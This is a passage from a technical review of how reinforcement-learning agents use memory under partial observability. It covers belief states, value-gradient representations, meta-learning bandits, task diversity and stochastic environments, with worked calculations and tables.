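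The transplant shows that the memory contains information another agent can learn to use. This is more than a probe shows, but it does not prove that the first agent used all of that information. The experiment with shortened memories provides some of the missing evidence. The later results of Yamin and colleagues and of Li and colleagues concern the minimum a good agent must remember, not how much of the hidden world a trained network will track.

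### How close memory comes to the belief state

Agents might learn to store the whole belief state, since it is sufficient for acting optimally. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether an agent's internal state comes closer to the belief state as the agent learns to act well. They used environments simple enough that they could calculate or approximate the belief state.

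Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it by training a second network, T, to give high scores to genuine pairs (an internal state z and a belief b from the same moment) and low scores to mismatched pairs. For any such T,

$$I(z;b) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[T(z,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[e^{T(z,b)}\right]$$

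If z and b are unrelated, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, so the right-hand side cannot exceed zero. If they are related, training T raises the right-hand side towards the true value.

Lambrechts reports results for five recurrent network designs. In the 50-step T-maze, an agent that remembers everything always knows which of the 102 possible states the world is in, so its memory can share at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information with the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the best possible return. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between shared information and return was 0.82. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other environments, including a mountain walk in which the agent has only noisy readings of its altitude.

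These correlations do not show that a better belief caused the better return, since training improves both. A high score on the measure also does not show that the network computes a belief. The belief is a function of past observations and actions, so a network that stored all of them would get the highest possible score without calculating any probabilities.

The treasure's location accounts for only one of the 6.67 bits, so a network that stores 6.5 bits must hold at least 5.5 about the agent's position in the corridor. Choosing moves requires much less, since the best move is the same in every corridor cell. Li and colleagues calculated that one bit is enough to copy an expert. These networks, however, learned to estimate the return from each action, which depends on the distance to the treasure. With a discount factor of 0.98, a reward of 4 is worth 3.27 at a distance of ten steps and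 1.78 at forty. Lambrechts makes the more general point that estimating returns usually takes a richer summary of the past than acting does.

### Only what the action needs

On the alternative view, a network stores only the part of the belief that its output depends on. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, give a precise version of this view for physical control, where the world state x is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and the action u is a set of forces.

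Let V(x) be the lowest total future cost that an agent can achieve from x. A good action balances the effort of pushing against the benefit of moving x somewhere cheaper, and the benefit depends on how steeply V rises or falls in each direction. Control theorists call this slope the co-state, λ = ∇V(x). If effort costs ½uᵀRu and forces affect the world state through a matrix g(x), the best action is

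$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^{\top} \lambda$$

A network that carries λ forward therefore has what it needs from memory, if it can work out g from its observations. When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, λ equals Px̂, where x̂ is the best estimate of the world state and P is a matrix that can be calculated in advance. The memory then holds a transformed estimate and can leave out how uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty can't always be left out. An agent with an unreliable cue, for example, may need to know how sure it is before deciding whether to look again.

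Leeftink and colleagues tested whether training on reward produces such a memory. Their agents had to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its two variables. The researchers calculated 500 optimal runs, then fitted linear probes to predict the true λ from the agents' internal states. As a baseline, a probe given the world state itself explained 87 per cent of the variation in λ on the optimal runs, so a probe of a network that tracked the world state perfectly and did nothing else would score about the same.

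Of six recurrent designs, only S6 clearly beat that baseline, with 91 per cent. Four others were close to the baseline, and the LSTM was well below it, at 73 per cent. S6's result may not mean that it represents λ. The baseline uses only linear functions of the world state, so a network that also stored, say, the squares of the state variables could beat it without representing λ itself.

When Leeftink and colleagues added a second training objective that pulled the internal state towards the slope of the agent's own cost estimates, all but one of the designs beat the baseline, and the GRU rose from 87 to 95 per cent. Their internal states also reflected the world state more accurately. Leeftink and colleagues call the two views "nested rather than opposed", since the belief contains what an agent could use and the value gradient identifies the part it needs to act. But in their experiments,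 reward alone mostly produced networks that looked like state trackers.

### A hidden variable that doesn't matter

The two views lead to different predictions about a hidden variable that the agent receives readings of but that never affects its reward. Networks should track the variable if they learn the whole belief, but drop it if they learn only what their output depends on, because its value doesn't change the expected return.

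The drifting random numbers that Lambrechts added to the T-maze provide this test. At each step, every number changes by a random amount, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it, with noise of the same typical size as the change. Tracking a number properly takes memory because, in the long run, the best estimate combines about 62 per cent of the newest reading with 38 per cent of the previous estimate.

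During training, the agent stored less and less information about the drifting numbers and more about the maze, and both trends continued long after it had reached the best possible return. The same happened on the mountain walk, where agents also took longer to learn when there were more irrelevant numbers. This favours the second view as a description of the direction in which training changes what agents store.

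The networks did not discard all the irrelevant information, but some of what remained may not be memory. The newest reading enters the internal state at every step as part of the observation, and that reading alone reveals a good deal about the belief. A network also loses no reward for keeping useless information unless it interferes with something useful.

### Separating memory from other difficulties

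An agent may fail at a task with hidden information because of poor memory, poor exploration, a badly chosen learning rate or a network that is too small. To separate these causes, Tao and colleagues chose only "memory improvable" environments for POBAX, a benchmark that covers several kinds of hidden information. In these environments, agents with more information do better.

| Environment | What the agent has to remember or work out |
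|---|---|
| T-maze | A cue from the first cell |
| RockSample | Which rocks are worth collecting, from unreliable readings |
| Battleship | Where it has already fired, and with what result |
| Walking robots, speeds only | The positions of its joints |
| Walking robots, single images | Its speed, and limbs that are out of view |
| Mazes with a view of 3 × 2 cells | Its own location and the goal's |
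| Crafter, a survival game, with the inventory hidden | What it is carrying |

Tao and colleagues tested a recurrent network, the same network with an extra training objective designed for partial observability, and a transformer. All three beat a memoryless agent in these environments, so memory helped with every kind of hidden information in the table. They still did worse than an agent with more information, so none of them got the full benefit of memory.

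In RockSample, a rover tests rocks with a sensor that is always right at zero distance and right 75 per cent of the time at the greatest distance. The better-informed agent saw its latest reading for every rock. It also had a recurrent network, because that worked better than a memoryless one even with the extra information, so part of the gap between the agents may come from the network.

The benchmark excludes some tasks. Memoryless agents already do well on several standard tasks where noise is the only difficulty. Reciting a shuffled pack of cards backwards tests little besides the length of memory. In a third maze, the agents struggled to explore and rarely found a reward, so a low score would be weak evidence about memory. Tuning can also hide the value of memory. An older benchmark, POPGym, had suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship, and Tao and colleagues attribute such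 disagreements to differences in training settings and test methods.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, construct problems whose memory demands they can set. Researchers usually make a memory task harder by lengthening it, but this also changes the rest of the problem. In a longer T-maze, the agent must remember the cue for longer, but it also finds the treasure less often while exploring. Ideally, the memory demands would change while the problem stayed the same for an agent that already knew the belief state.

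They define the demand as a set of time steps, D, such that the observations and actions at those steps predict the next world state and reward as well as the entire past does:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid \text{all steps up to } t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid \text{steps in } D)$$

If the agent observes the whole world state, D only has to contain the current step. At the junction of a T-maze, D has to contain the current step and the first. Several sets may work for the same history, so Wang and colleagues suggest using the smallest, or the one whose earliest step is most recent.

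In one family of problems, each new observation is the fractional part of a weighted sum of the previous k observations. For example, if k = 2 and both weights are 1, the observations 0.7 and 0.6 are followed by 0.3, because they add up to 1.3. An agent that has forgotten either number can't predict the next one, because every value is equally likely. Raising k by one gives the agent one more observation to remember. The designers can also let the weights change during an episode or between episodes, so that the agent has to use the same memories in different ways.

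Because this definition concerns prediction rather than good choices, Lambrechts's drifting numbers would add to the demand, even though an agent can ignore them without losing any reward. Problems of this kind therefore measure what it takes to track the whole belief, which may be more than an agent needs.

### Why hidden information may not produce memory

Reward can be a weak training signal for memory, even in tasks where memory would increase reward. At the start of training, the network doesn't use stored cues, so storing one brings no extra reward. It also doesn't store cues reliably, so learning to read them brings no extra reward either, and the two abilities have to develop together. The learning signal must also pass back from the reward to the step where the cue was stored, and in many recurrent networks it shrinks along the way. If it shrinks by 10 per cent per step, about 0.5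 per cent remains after 50 steps.

The agent also has to come across the reward. This was easier for Lambrechts's T-maze agents because their random exploratory moves went right, towards the junction, half the time instead of a quarter. In another part of the thesis, Lambrechts found that networks learned better if they started training with many stable patterns of activity, which can hold information indefinitely. A procedure for creating such patterns before training improved both memory and learning.

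An older remedy is to train the memory with a signal other than reward. Wayne, Hung and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) with an agent called MERLIN. They found that reinforcement learning struggled with simple tasks once enough was hidden from the agent, even when the agent had a large memory, because it also had to store the right information in a usable form. MERLIN learned to compress each moment into a short description from which it could reconstruct what it had observed and predict what would come next. It stored these descriptions in a memory that its policy could read. Reconstruction and prediction provide a learning signal at every step, long before any reward depends on the memory.

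The same idea has reappeared in several forms, such as the position-prediction loss in ForageWorld, a simulated foraging environment. Lambrechts found that agents often learned faster when they also predicted extra information about the world state that was available only during training. The drawback is that an agent trained to predict all of its observations has reason to track details that don't matter for reward, such as the drifting numbers in the T-maze. Leeftink and colleagues' second objective avoids this in principle, because a variable with no effect on future cost has a slope of zero.

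Agents do not always need prediction losses to learn memory. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues learned from reward alone, but they had about two billion steps of experience and received a reward at every step, whereas a T-maze agent receives its reward only at the end of the corridor.

### How much a simple memory can do

The type of recurrent network matters too. Many recent designs have a linear memory, meaning that at each step the network multiplies its old internal state by a matrix and adds a term computed from the new input. These networks are fast to train because a computer can process many time steps in parallel. They also do well on tasks with hidden information, which is surprising because Bayes' rule is not linear.

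Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain it by taking logarithms. Suppose the world state changes without any randomness and no two world states ever lead to the same next one. Let w hold one number for each world state, namely the logarithm of its probability before rescaling. The belief update then becomes

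$$w_t = P\,w_{t-1} + \log O(o_t \mid \cdot)$$

P only rearranges the entries of w to follow changes in the world state, and the last term is the log-probability of the new observation in each world state. The network recovers the belief by exponentiating the entries of w and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

In the T-maze with the faulty cue, the treasure stays where it is, so P changes nothing. Each look that shows "up" adds log 0.8 to the entry for "up" and log 0.2 to the entry for "down", which widens the gap between them by log 4, or 1.39. After two such looks the gap is 2.77, which means odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, the same result Bayes' rule gave before. Because the memory is a running total, nothing in it fades, and a learning signal that travels back through it does not shrink.

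The exact result is narrow. It doesn't cover the agent's own position in a T-maze, for instance, because an agent that moves left from the second cell and one that bumps into the wall in the first end up in the same place. Randomness also breaks it. For worlds where the usual changes fail with a small probability of order ε, Zhao and colleagues construct an approximate version:

$$w_t = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{t-1} + \delta \log O(o_t \mid \cdot)$$

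The number δ controls how quickly the memory fades, and this fading lets new evidence overwrite outdated memory after an unexpected change. As ε falls, the share of steps on which this memory picks the wrong world state shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), the same rate as for the best nonlinear method. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts this share by a factor of nearly seven.

These constructions need one number for every world state, which is feasible for a small maze but not for a house. They also show only what a linear memory can hold, which may differ from what it learns to hold in training. Leeftink and colleagues found that a linear memory can in principle hold the value gradient as well, but of the four linear designs they trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly did better than a perfect state tracker would. S6 also earned the highest return on two simulated humanoid robots without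 their second objective, and adding that objective helped it little. Without the objective, the GRU, whose memory is not linear, had the lowest return on both robots and became unstable in long training runs on one of them. Adding the objective improved its return and removed the instability.

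## Variety of tasks and time to learn them

An agent that trains in a single environment may have to remember cues, walls or speeds, but the rules stay the same, so training can store them in the network's weights. An agent that trains on many tasks also has to work out which task it faces from the results of its actions.

How much an agent gains from remembering earlier outcomes depends on how much its tasks vary and how long it has with each one. In the T-maze with a coloured light whose meaning changes between episodes, an agent with a fixed rule turns correctly on ten of its twenty trips on average. An agent that remembers how its first trip turned out only has to guess once, so it averages 19.5. If red meant "up" in every episode, the weights could store that fact, and the agent wouldn't need to discover it each time. If each episode had only one trip, the agent would learn the light's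 meaning too late to use it.

### Memory as a learning procedure

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, investigated when an agent should learn within its lifetime and when it should rely on fixed behaviour. They used a common form of meta-reinforcement learning called RL², in which the agent is a recurrent network. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The environment draws a task at random, such as a gambling machine whose arms have unknown payoffs, and does not reveal which task it drew. The network's internal state returns to its starting value.
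2. At each time step, the network receives its previous action, the reward that followed and a clock reading.
3. The network combines these inputs with its old internal state to produce a new internal state and a probability for each possible action.
4. The agent acts, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until its lifetime ends. The weights stay fixed throughout.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the reward for the whole lifetime, and the environment draws a new task.

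In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the learning algorithm receives the reward. Here the network also receives the reward and the action that earned it, so its internal state can record which actions were rewarded. Suppose each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the unknown probability of a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the arm's expected reward is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). After three successes in four pulls, for example, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. A network that keeps these two counts for each arm and updates them after every pull is learning, although its weights never change. The clock matters because information is less useful when there is little time left to use it.

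The agent can learn to explore without being programmed to. A pull that loses reward now can lead to more reward later in the lifetime, and training favours weights that produce such pulls if they raise the total. Researchers train language models in a similar way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training a model on several attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then testing it on games it has not trained on, such as Mastermind.

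### When learning is worth the time

Lange and Sprekeler mainly study a gambling machine with two arms. A lifetime consists of T pulls. One arm always pays 0, and the other pays μ plus zero-mean random noise with standard deviation σ_l. The environment draws a new μ for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p.

The spread σ_p measures how much the tasks vary. When σ_p is small, the safe arm is almost always better. The noise σ_l determines how many pulls it takes to estimate μ, and T limits how many pulls are available.

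Consider an agent that pulls the uncertain arm n times and then forms an estimate, μ̂, from the prior and the rewards it received. For the remaining T − n pulls, it sticks to the uncertain arm if μ̂ is positive and to the safe arm otherwise. Its expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid n] = -n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. In the second term, **1**(μ̂ > 0) equals 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the average gain per remaining pull.

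Without noise, a single pull reveals μ exactly. The average gain per remaining pull is then the average of μ, counting negative values as 0. For a normal distribution with mean −1, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu, 0)] = \sigma_p\,\varphi(1/\sigma_p) - \Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. With σ_p = 1, it comes to 0.242 − 0.159, or 0.083. The agent pays 1 for its exploratory pull and gains 0.083 on each later one, so it needs about twelve more pulls to break even. Exploring pays only if the lifetime exceeds about 13 pulls.

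Halving the variety to σ_p = 0.5 makes the uncertain arm the better one in only 2.3 per cent of lifetimes, down from 16 per cent, and its advantage in those lifetimes is smaller. The average gain falls to 0.0042 per pull, so the lifetime has to exceed about 237 pulls, eighteen times as many as before.

Noise has a similar effect, as the same formula shows:

| Spread of tasks, σ_p | Noise, σ_l | Exploring pays once the lifetime exceeds about |
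|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 pulls |
| 1 | 0 | 13 pulls |
| 0.5 | 0 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 1 | 41 pulls |
| 1 | 2 | 163 pulls |

The figures with noise are slightly too high for an ideal agent, which could stop exploring after a few bad results instead of fixing n in advance.

An agent may therefore do best not to learn if the tasks are so alike that one fixed choice is nearly always right, or if they differ a great deal but take too long to tell apart. In the noisiest case in the table, an agent with 100 pulls should ignore the uncertain arm, even though that arm is better in 16 per cent of lifetimes.

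### Networks that learn and networks that don't

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on many combinations of spread, noise and lifetime. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on machines where the uncertain arm always averaged −1, so every pull of it was a loss. The networks' behavior largely matched the calculation. In one region they explored before settling on an arm, and in the other they always pulled the safe arm. The boundary between the regions was sharp, and as the lifetime grew, it moved as the calculation predicts.

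The networks' internal states also differed, even though all the networks had the same architecture and received the same kinds of input. Networks that explored settled into one of two patterns of activity, depending on which arm was better, while networks with fixed behaviour settled into the same pattern in both cases.

A small change in the task can produce a large change in behaviour because a little exploration may be worse than none. For a spread of 1, noise of 2 and a lifetime of 170 pulls, the formula gives an expected return of 0 with no exploration, −0.67 with one exploratory pull, −0.36 with two, about zero with three, and a peak of 0.17 with four. A learning algorithm that improves a policy by small steps can get stuck at no exploration, because the first steps towards the better policy reduce the return.

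Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points on a single task setting. An ideal agent would explore in this setting, but it was near the boundary beyond which exploring is no longer optimal. Some networks never tried the uncertain arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. In settings further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. Near the boundary, then, every network would have benefited from memory, but only some learned to use it.

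### Short and long lifetimes

Lange and Sprekeler found the same dependence on lifetime in a 6 × 6 grid world with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five cells and the largest in any of eleven, mostly further away. The agent could not see the rewards. It went back to its starting corner whenever it reached one, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly once it knew the way.

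Agents with training lifetimes of 10 steps repeatedly walked to the small reward. With 20 steps, agents searched for the medium reward, and with 50 they searched for the largest. After finding it, they returned by a shorter route than their first. When too little time remained for another trip, they switched to the small reward nearby.

These strategies transferred poorly to lifetimes of other lengths. Agents earned less reward per step the further the test lifetime was from the training lifetime, whether longer or shorter. An agent trained on short lifetimes and then given 100 steps kept using the strategy it had learned, although it now had time to find a better one.

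Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied how often a task repeats. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to play a three-armed gambling machine and Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average. The agent received no bonus for exploring. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1.

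| Average episodes per task | Three-armed machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agents also needed a context long enough to include earlier episodes. Cutting it from 1,024 tokens to 256 did not hurt performance on the gambling machine, but it lowered the Frozen Lake score from 0.67 to 0.12 because episodes there take up more tokens. With 32 tokens, the score on the gambling machine also dropped, to about zero.

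Some of the rise with n would occur even for a perfect learner, because shorter tasks leave less time to benefit from what it finds. Total reward is also an indirect sign of exploration, which Rentschler and Roberts wanted to show. But the collapse with a short context is good evidence that the agents were using their record of earlier episodes.

### Learning like an ideal statistician

Lange and Sprekeler's networks mostly matched an ideal agent. We would generally expect this because training maximises the average return over a mixture of tasks. The agent isn't told which task it has, so it must choose actions based on its history so far. The best action is therefore the one with the highest average return across tasks, with each task weighted by its probability given that history. These weights come from Bayes' rule, with the training mixture as the prior. An agent that always takes the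 best action in this sense is called Bayes-optimal.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks learn the ideal behaviour in practice. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a biased coin, and four tasks with two-armed gambling machines. All were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal behaviour. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and earnings were nearly indistinguishable from the ideal, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

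Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate a trained agent's internal state into the ideal agent's internal state. For a coin, the ideal agent's state is the number of heads and tails so far. Outputs computed from the translated states agreed closely with the trained agent's own outputs, so the trained agent's internal state held the right counts in some form.

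Translating in the other direction, from the ideal agent's states to the network's, worked less well. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal agent treats them identically, but a network may store them as different states because training doesn't reward it for forgetting the order. Lambrechts's networks similarly had little pressure to discard the last of their irrelevant information. On the gambling machines, Mikulik and colleagues could often translate the internal states of untrained networks about as accurately as those of trained ones, so the match in behaviour is stronger evidence there than the match in internal states.

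Mikulik and colleagues point out that the result depends on training reaching the best policy. The 1,000 networks near Lange and Sprekeler's boundary show that training can fail to do this even with two arms. A Bayes-optimal agent also may not learn much, because when its lifetime is short, the Bayes-optimal policy may be to pull the safe arm every time.

An agent trained on a mixture of tasks takes its prior from that mixture, even if the tasks it meets later are different. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such agents treat an unfamiliar situation as though they knew the probabilities involved, and that they maximize average return and ignore its spread. The paper's modified training procedures produced agents that responded to both risk and unfamiliarity.

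### Hidden information in visible tasks

A task can contain hidden information even when the agent sees the whole world state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are. The robot could also look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time.

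In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours using the map. Maps of new zoos are just as complete, but the robot may misread them because it has not seen enough maps to learn to read them all. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows instead, although this was the worse strategy in every zoo where it trained.

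Ghosh and colleagues describe generalization to new levels as a partially observable problem. The agent's training experience is compatible with many possible environments. Entering a new level is like facing one of these environments, drawn at random in proportion to its probability given that experience, without being told which it is. They prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return on new levels, provided the prior over environments is right. Early events in an episode can give information about which environment the agent is in, so the best policy generally needs memory.

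In their main illustration, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. A standard algorithm learned to repeat the same answer for a given picture. This is ideal for pictures the agent has learned to name, but if its first answer is wrong, it keeps repeating it and losing points.

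Suppose a new picture has three possible labels, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. An agent that remembers its guesses can try them in that order and makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best reactive policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives an average of about 1.7 wrong guesses here. An agent that always guesses the most likely label never finishes in 40 per cent of episodes.

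Once the network has learned the names of the training pictures, memory does not increase the training reward, so training does not encourage the network to develop it, even though it would help with new pictures. The failure near Lange and Sprekeler's boundary is different, because some networks there did not learn to use memory even though it would have increased their training reward.

Having few training levels also hurt performance in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with computer-generated games. In a maze game with 50 training levels, a standard agent's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. Their alternative method trained four policies on overlapping samples of levels and penalised them for disagreeing. It avoided this decline, and with 200 levels it beat the standard agent in three out of four games. The results support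 their account of the uncertainty, but they do not show that agents learn to resolve it during an episode, because the combined policies have no memory.

Training on more levels would make the zookeeper's problem easier because the robot would learn to read maps, but it would not reveal a gambling machine's hidden payoffs. In tasks with hidden information like this, more variety makes it harder for the agent to rely on what its weights already store, so a procedure for learning during the task becomes useful.

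### How many tasks it takes

Lange and Sprekeler drew a new task for every lifetime, so their networks could never memorise them all. When the number of training tasks is limited, a network can instead store a solution for each task in its weights and use its memory only to identify the current task. This works well on the training tasks but not on new ones.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, measured where one option replaces the other. They generated random decision problems with 16 states and five actions. The agent could always see the current state but had to discover what its actions did and which states were rewarding. They trained four networks on 128,000 recorded runs each, taken from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different tasks. The table gives the largest percentage drop during a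 run in each network's error in predicting the best action.

| Training tasks | Improvement on training tasks | Improvement on new tasks | Steps to reach 80% on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 tasks adapted well to those tasks and hardly at all to others. The ability to learn new tasks appeared somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training tasks. On its own training tasks, the network with 100 tasks reached 80 per cent after 880 steps, while the network with 128,000 needed 5,200, because recognising a familiar task takes less evidence than learning an unfamiliar one. The network that could not learn new tasks would therefore have scored better on a short test of familiar ones. Greater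 variety can also lengthen the lifetime an agent needs, and lifetime determined whether learning was worthwhile in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit.

These networks learned by imitating the best action at each step rather than by trial and error. An agent that trains on reward alone might need more tasks, or might settle on fixed behaviour however many tasks it trains on. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning concerns DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a larger pool of training tasks always raised this agent's median score, especially when it had only a few attempts at each test task. This seems to conflict with the slower learning that Wang and colleagues observed, but the two studies differ in their tasks, training methods and measures of speed.

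The figure of 10,000 does not apply generally. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) derives guarantees on how many training tasks are enough for nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. For its method, which first estimates the distribution of tasks and then trains a policy on the estimate, the number depends on the distribution's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which tasks can differ. A thousand mazes may therefore cover a family well if only the position of the goal varies, but not if the walls and controls vary too.

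The spread of training tasks matters separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the two independently in 480 models trained by ordinary supervised learning. The number of tasks ranged from 4 to 2,048, and their spread, set by an angle, ranged from 15 to 180 degrees. Some models learned only their training tasks. Others could learn new tasks from the same range but failed outside it. Only models with both enough tasks and enough spread did well on tasks unlike any in training, and adding more tasks did not make up for a narrow range.

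Other studies outside reinforcement learning report similar results. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it tested. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that, for robots that copy a behaviour from a recorded example, the variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) studied networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. These networks learned new environments from context only if training had combined many different environments with a long enough context. This is consistent with Rentschler and Roberts's finding that repetition does not help an agent that cannot remember it.

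### Whether the ability lasts

The ability to learn new tasks can appear during training and then fade. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it peaked after 2,000 rounds of training with 100 tasks, after 14,000 with 1,000 tasks and after 72,000 with 10,000. After its peak, each network kept improving on its training tasks but got worse on new ones. With 128,000 tasks, performance on new tasks was highest when training stopped at 80,000 rounds, so it is unknown whether it would have declined with more training.

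Memorising many tasks takes longer than finding a general procedure, which can explain why networks find the general procedure first and memorise later. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses this in a simple model of text, where each document comes from one of D topics and each topic has its own probabilities for K different words. Learning every topic means estimating about D × K numbers, so the data required grows with D. A general rule for predicting the next word from the words so far has about K² numbers, however many topics there are. When D is large enough, the network learns the general rule first and uses it until it has enough data to learn the topics individually. With more topics, the network uses the general rule for longer, but it still eventually abandons the rule if the set of topics is fixed and training is unlimited.

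The memorised solution may not completely replace learning from context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined transformers after this ability had disappeared and found that the networks relied on associations stored in their weights but still used the context to narrow them down. This hybrid strategy shared parts of the network with learning from context. Learning from context could not develop quickly by itself, and appeared only while the hybrid that later displaced it was slowly forming.

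Variety can also hinder learning through weight updates. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession without freezing the weights. Each task was to make a target object by combining others in the right order. The agent saw the whole grid and the target but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects never changed, so the weights could store them.

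With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures in each set, the agents kept improving, from a success rate of 0.69 at the end of the first set to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, they started every new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but then improved little, scoring 0.79 after the third set and 0.81 after the tenth. Their success rate on the first set, however, rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents kept refining what all the tasks had in common but largely stopped learning what was particular to the new ones. Most settings had only three training runs, but the plateau also appeared with larger networks, with a transformer, with three continual-learning methods and in a separate physics game.

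## Random events and changing worlds

A gambling machine's payoffs stay the same for an agent's whole lifetime, so what the agent learns about them early on remains true. Other environments change during an episode, at random or in ways the agent doesn't see. Chance alone gives an agent no reason to remember anything, as in the T-maze with random moves. When the agent cannot see the results of random events, those events can make memory more valuable or worthless.

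### A corridor with gusts

Suppose an agent has to walk eight cells along a corridor and turn through a side door. It can turn only once, and turning anywhere else ends the episode without a reward. The corridor is either calm or gusty, and in a gusty corridor each attempted step fails with probability 0.2, leaving the agent where it was. The agent may or may not see its position. What it needs in order to do as well as possible differs in each case:

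| | Position visible | Position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | A fixed sequence: eight steps, then turn | A count of its steps |
| Gusty | A reaction: walk until level with the door, then turn | A belief about its position |

In the calm corridor, the same nine actions work every time. A reactive policy can produce them if the agent sees its position; otherwise, the agent has to count its steps. With gusts, the fixed sequence usually fails, because all eight steps succeed only 17 per cent of the time. An agent that sees its position still always finds the door without memory, though it arrives later.

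When gusts can make steps fail and the agent cannot see its position, memory helps more if the agent can sense the gusts. An agent that senses every gust can count only its successful steps and always find the door. An agent that senses none does best to turn after nine or ten attempts, and is then at the door 30 per cent of the time. If an agent senses half the gusts, a step on which it senses none succeeded with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. Turning after eight or nine such steps finds the door 39 per cent of the time. A memoryless agent can only turn at a random moment, which works at most 4 per cent of the time, with or without gusts. Undetectable gusts therefore reduce the benefit of memory from 96 percentage points to 26.

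An agent without memory cannot tell hidden information from chance. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for random environments, distinguishes between noise in the agent's actions, random outside events, gradual drift and parts of the world state that the agent cannot observe. These unobserved parts make the future look more random than it is, and remembering earlier observations can sometimes remove this extra uncertainty.

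### Games that always play out the same way

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to train agents on Atari games, every game originally began in the same state, and the same actions led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tests this with an algorithm called the Brute. It builds a tree of all the histories it has experienced, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better path. Because outcomes never vary, the Brute needs only one visit to a branch to learn its value. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

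The paper's remedy is "sticky actions". At every step, the environment ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. This delays a new action by only a third of a step on average, but a plan that changes action twenty times has a 0.3 per cent chance of every change taking effect on time. The table compares average scores for the Brute and DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from recent screen images.

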